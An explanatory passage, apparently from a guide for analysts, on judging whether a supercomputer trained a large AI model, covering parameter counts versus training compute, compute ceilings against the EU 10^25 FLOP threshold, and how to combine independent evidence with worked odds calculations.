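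A supercomputer with enormous memory can load a model that it could never train properly, because memory limits how many parameters it can hold, while speed and time limit how much it can train them. Developers often use 20 training tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb for dense models. A dense model with 14.5 trillion parameters would then need 290 trillion tokens and 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take the Sunway machine about 800 years. A mixture-of-experts design avoids most of this computation because each token uses only a small fraction of the parameters.

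An analyst who sees a headline about a model with trillions of parameters should look for the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Without them, the total parameter count is almost useless as evidence of training compute.

### Why a ceiling doesn't prove that a run took place

LineShine could plausibly have trained a model above the EU threshold. At its mixed-benchmark speed of 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s, it would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 15 days. Real training would be slower, because the benchmark is a single, very regular calculation, but at a third of that speed it would still take 44 days. This isn't evidence that the Shenzhen centre has trained such a model, since the centre may have used the machine only for climate simulations or for hundreds of small projects. The American export listing of the centre contains nothing about training runs.

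A ceiling on an institute's compute is much stronger evidence that a training run didn't happen than that one did, as with the university that rented 500 H100s. Ruling out a run this way is a mistake only if the institute had other machines or the chip count is wrong, and an outside analyst can check both.

To move from "possible" to "probable", the analyst needs separate pieces of evidence that would be unlikely if no large run had happened. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10% probability that a centre trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. The centre's electricity use then stays unusually high for six weeks, which the analyst considers four times as likely if the run happened. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the centre also advertises for engineers to maintain a very large training run, and the analyst considers that five times as likely if the run happened, the probability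 rises to 69%. The starting probability and both ratios are guesses, so this calculation illustrates how to combine evidence and is not a measurement.

The method works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*, UChicago News and many other outlets reported that Solstice would have 100,000 GPUs, but they were all covering the same announcement, so together they are no stronger evidence than a single report. A grid connection, a delivery record and a scientist's paper thanking Solstice for machine time would be far stronger evidence, because three different organisations would have produced them for different reasons.

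The most convincing evidence would be a published model whose paper names the machine, the dates, the active parameters and the tokens. An analyst could then check whether the architecture-based estimate fits under the machine's ceiling for those dates. If the model stays unpublished, outside evidence can show that a machine was large enough, running and busy, but the rest would have to come from the scheduler log or a witness.
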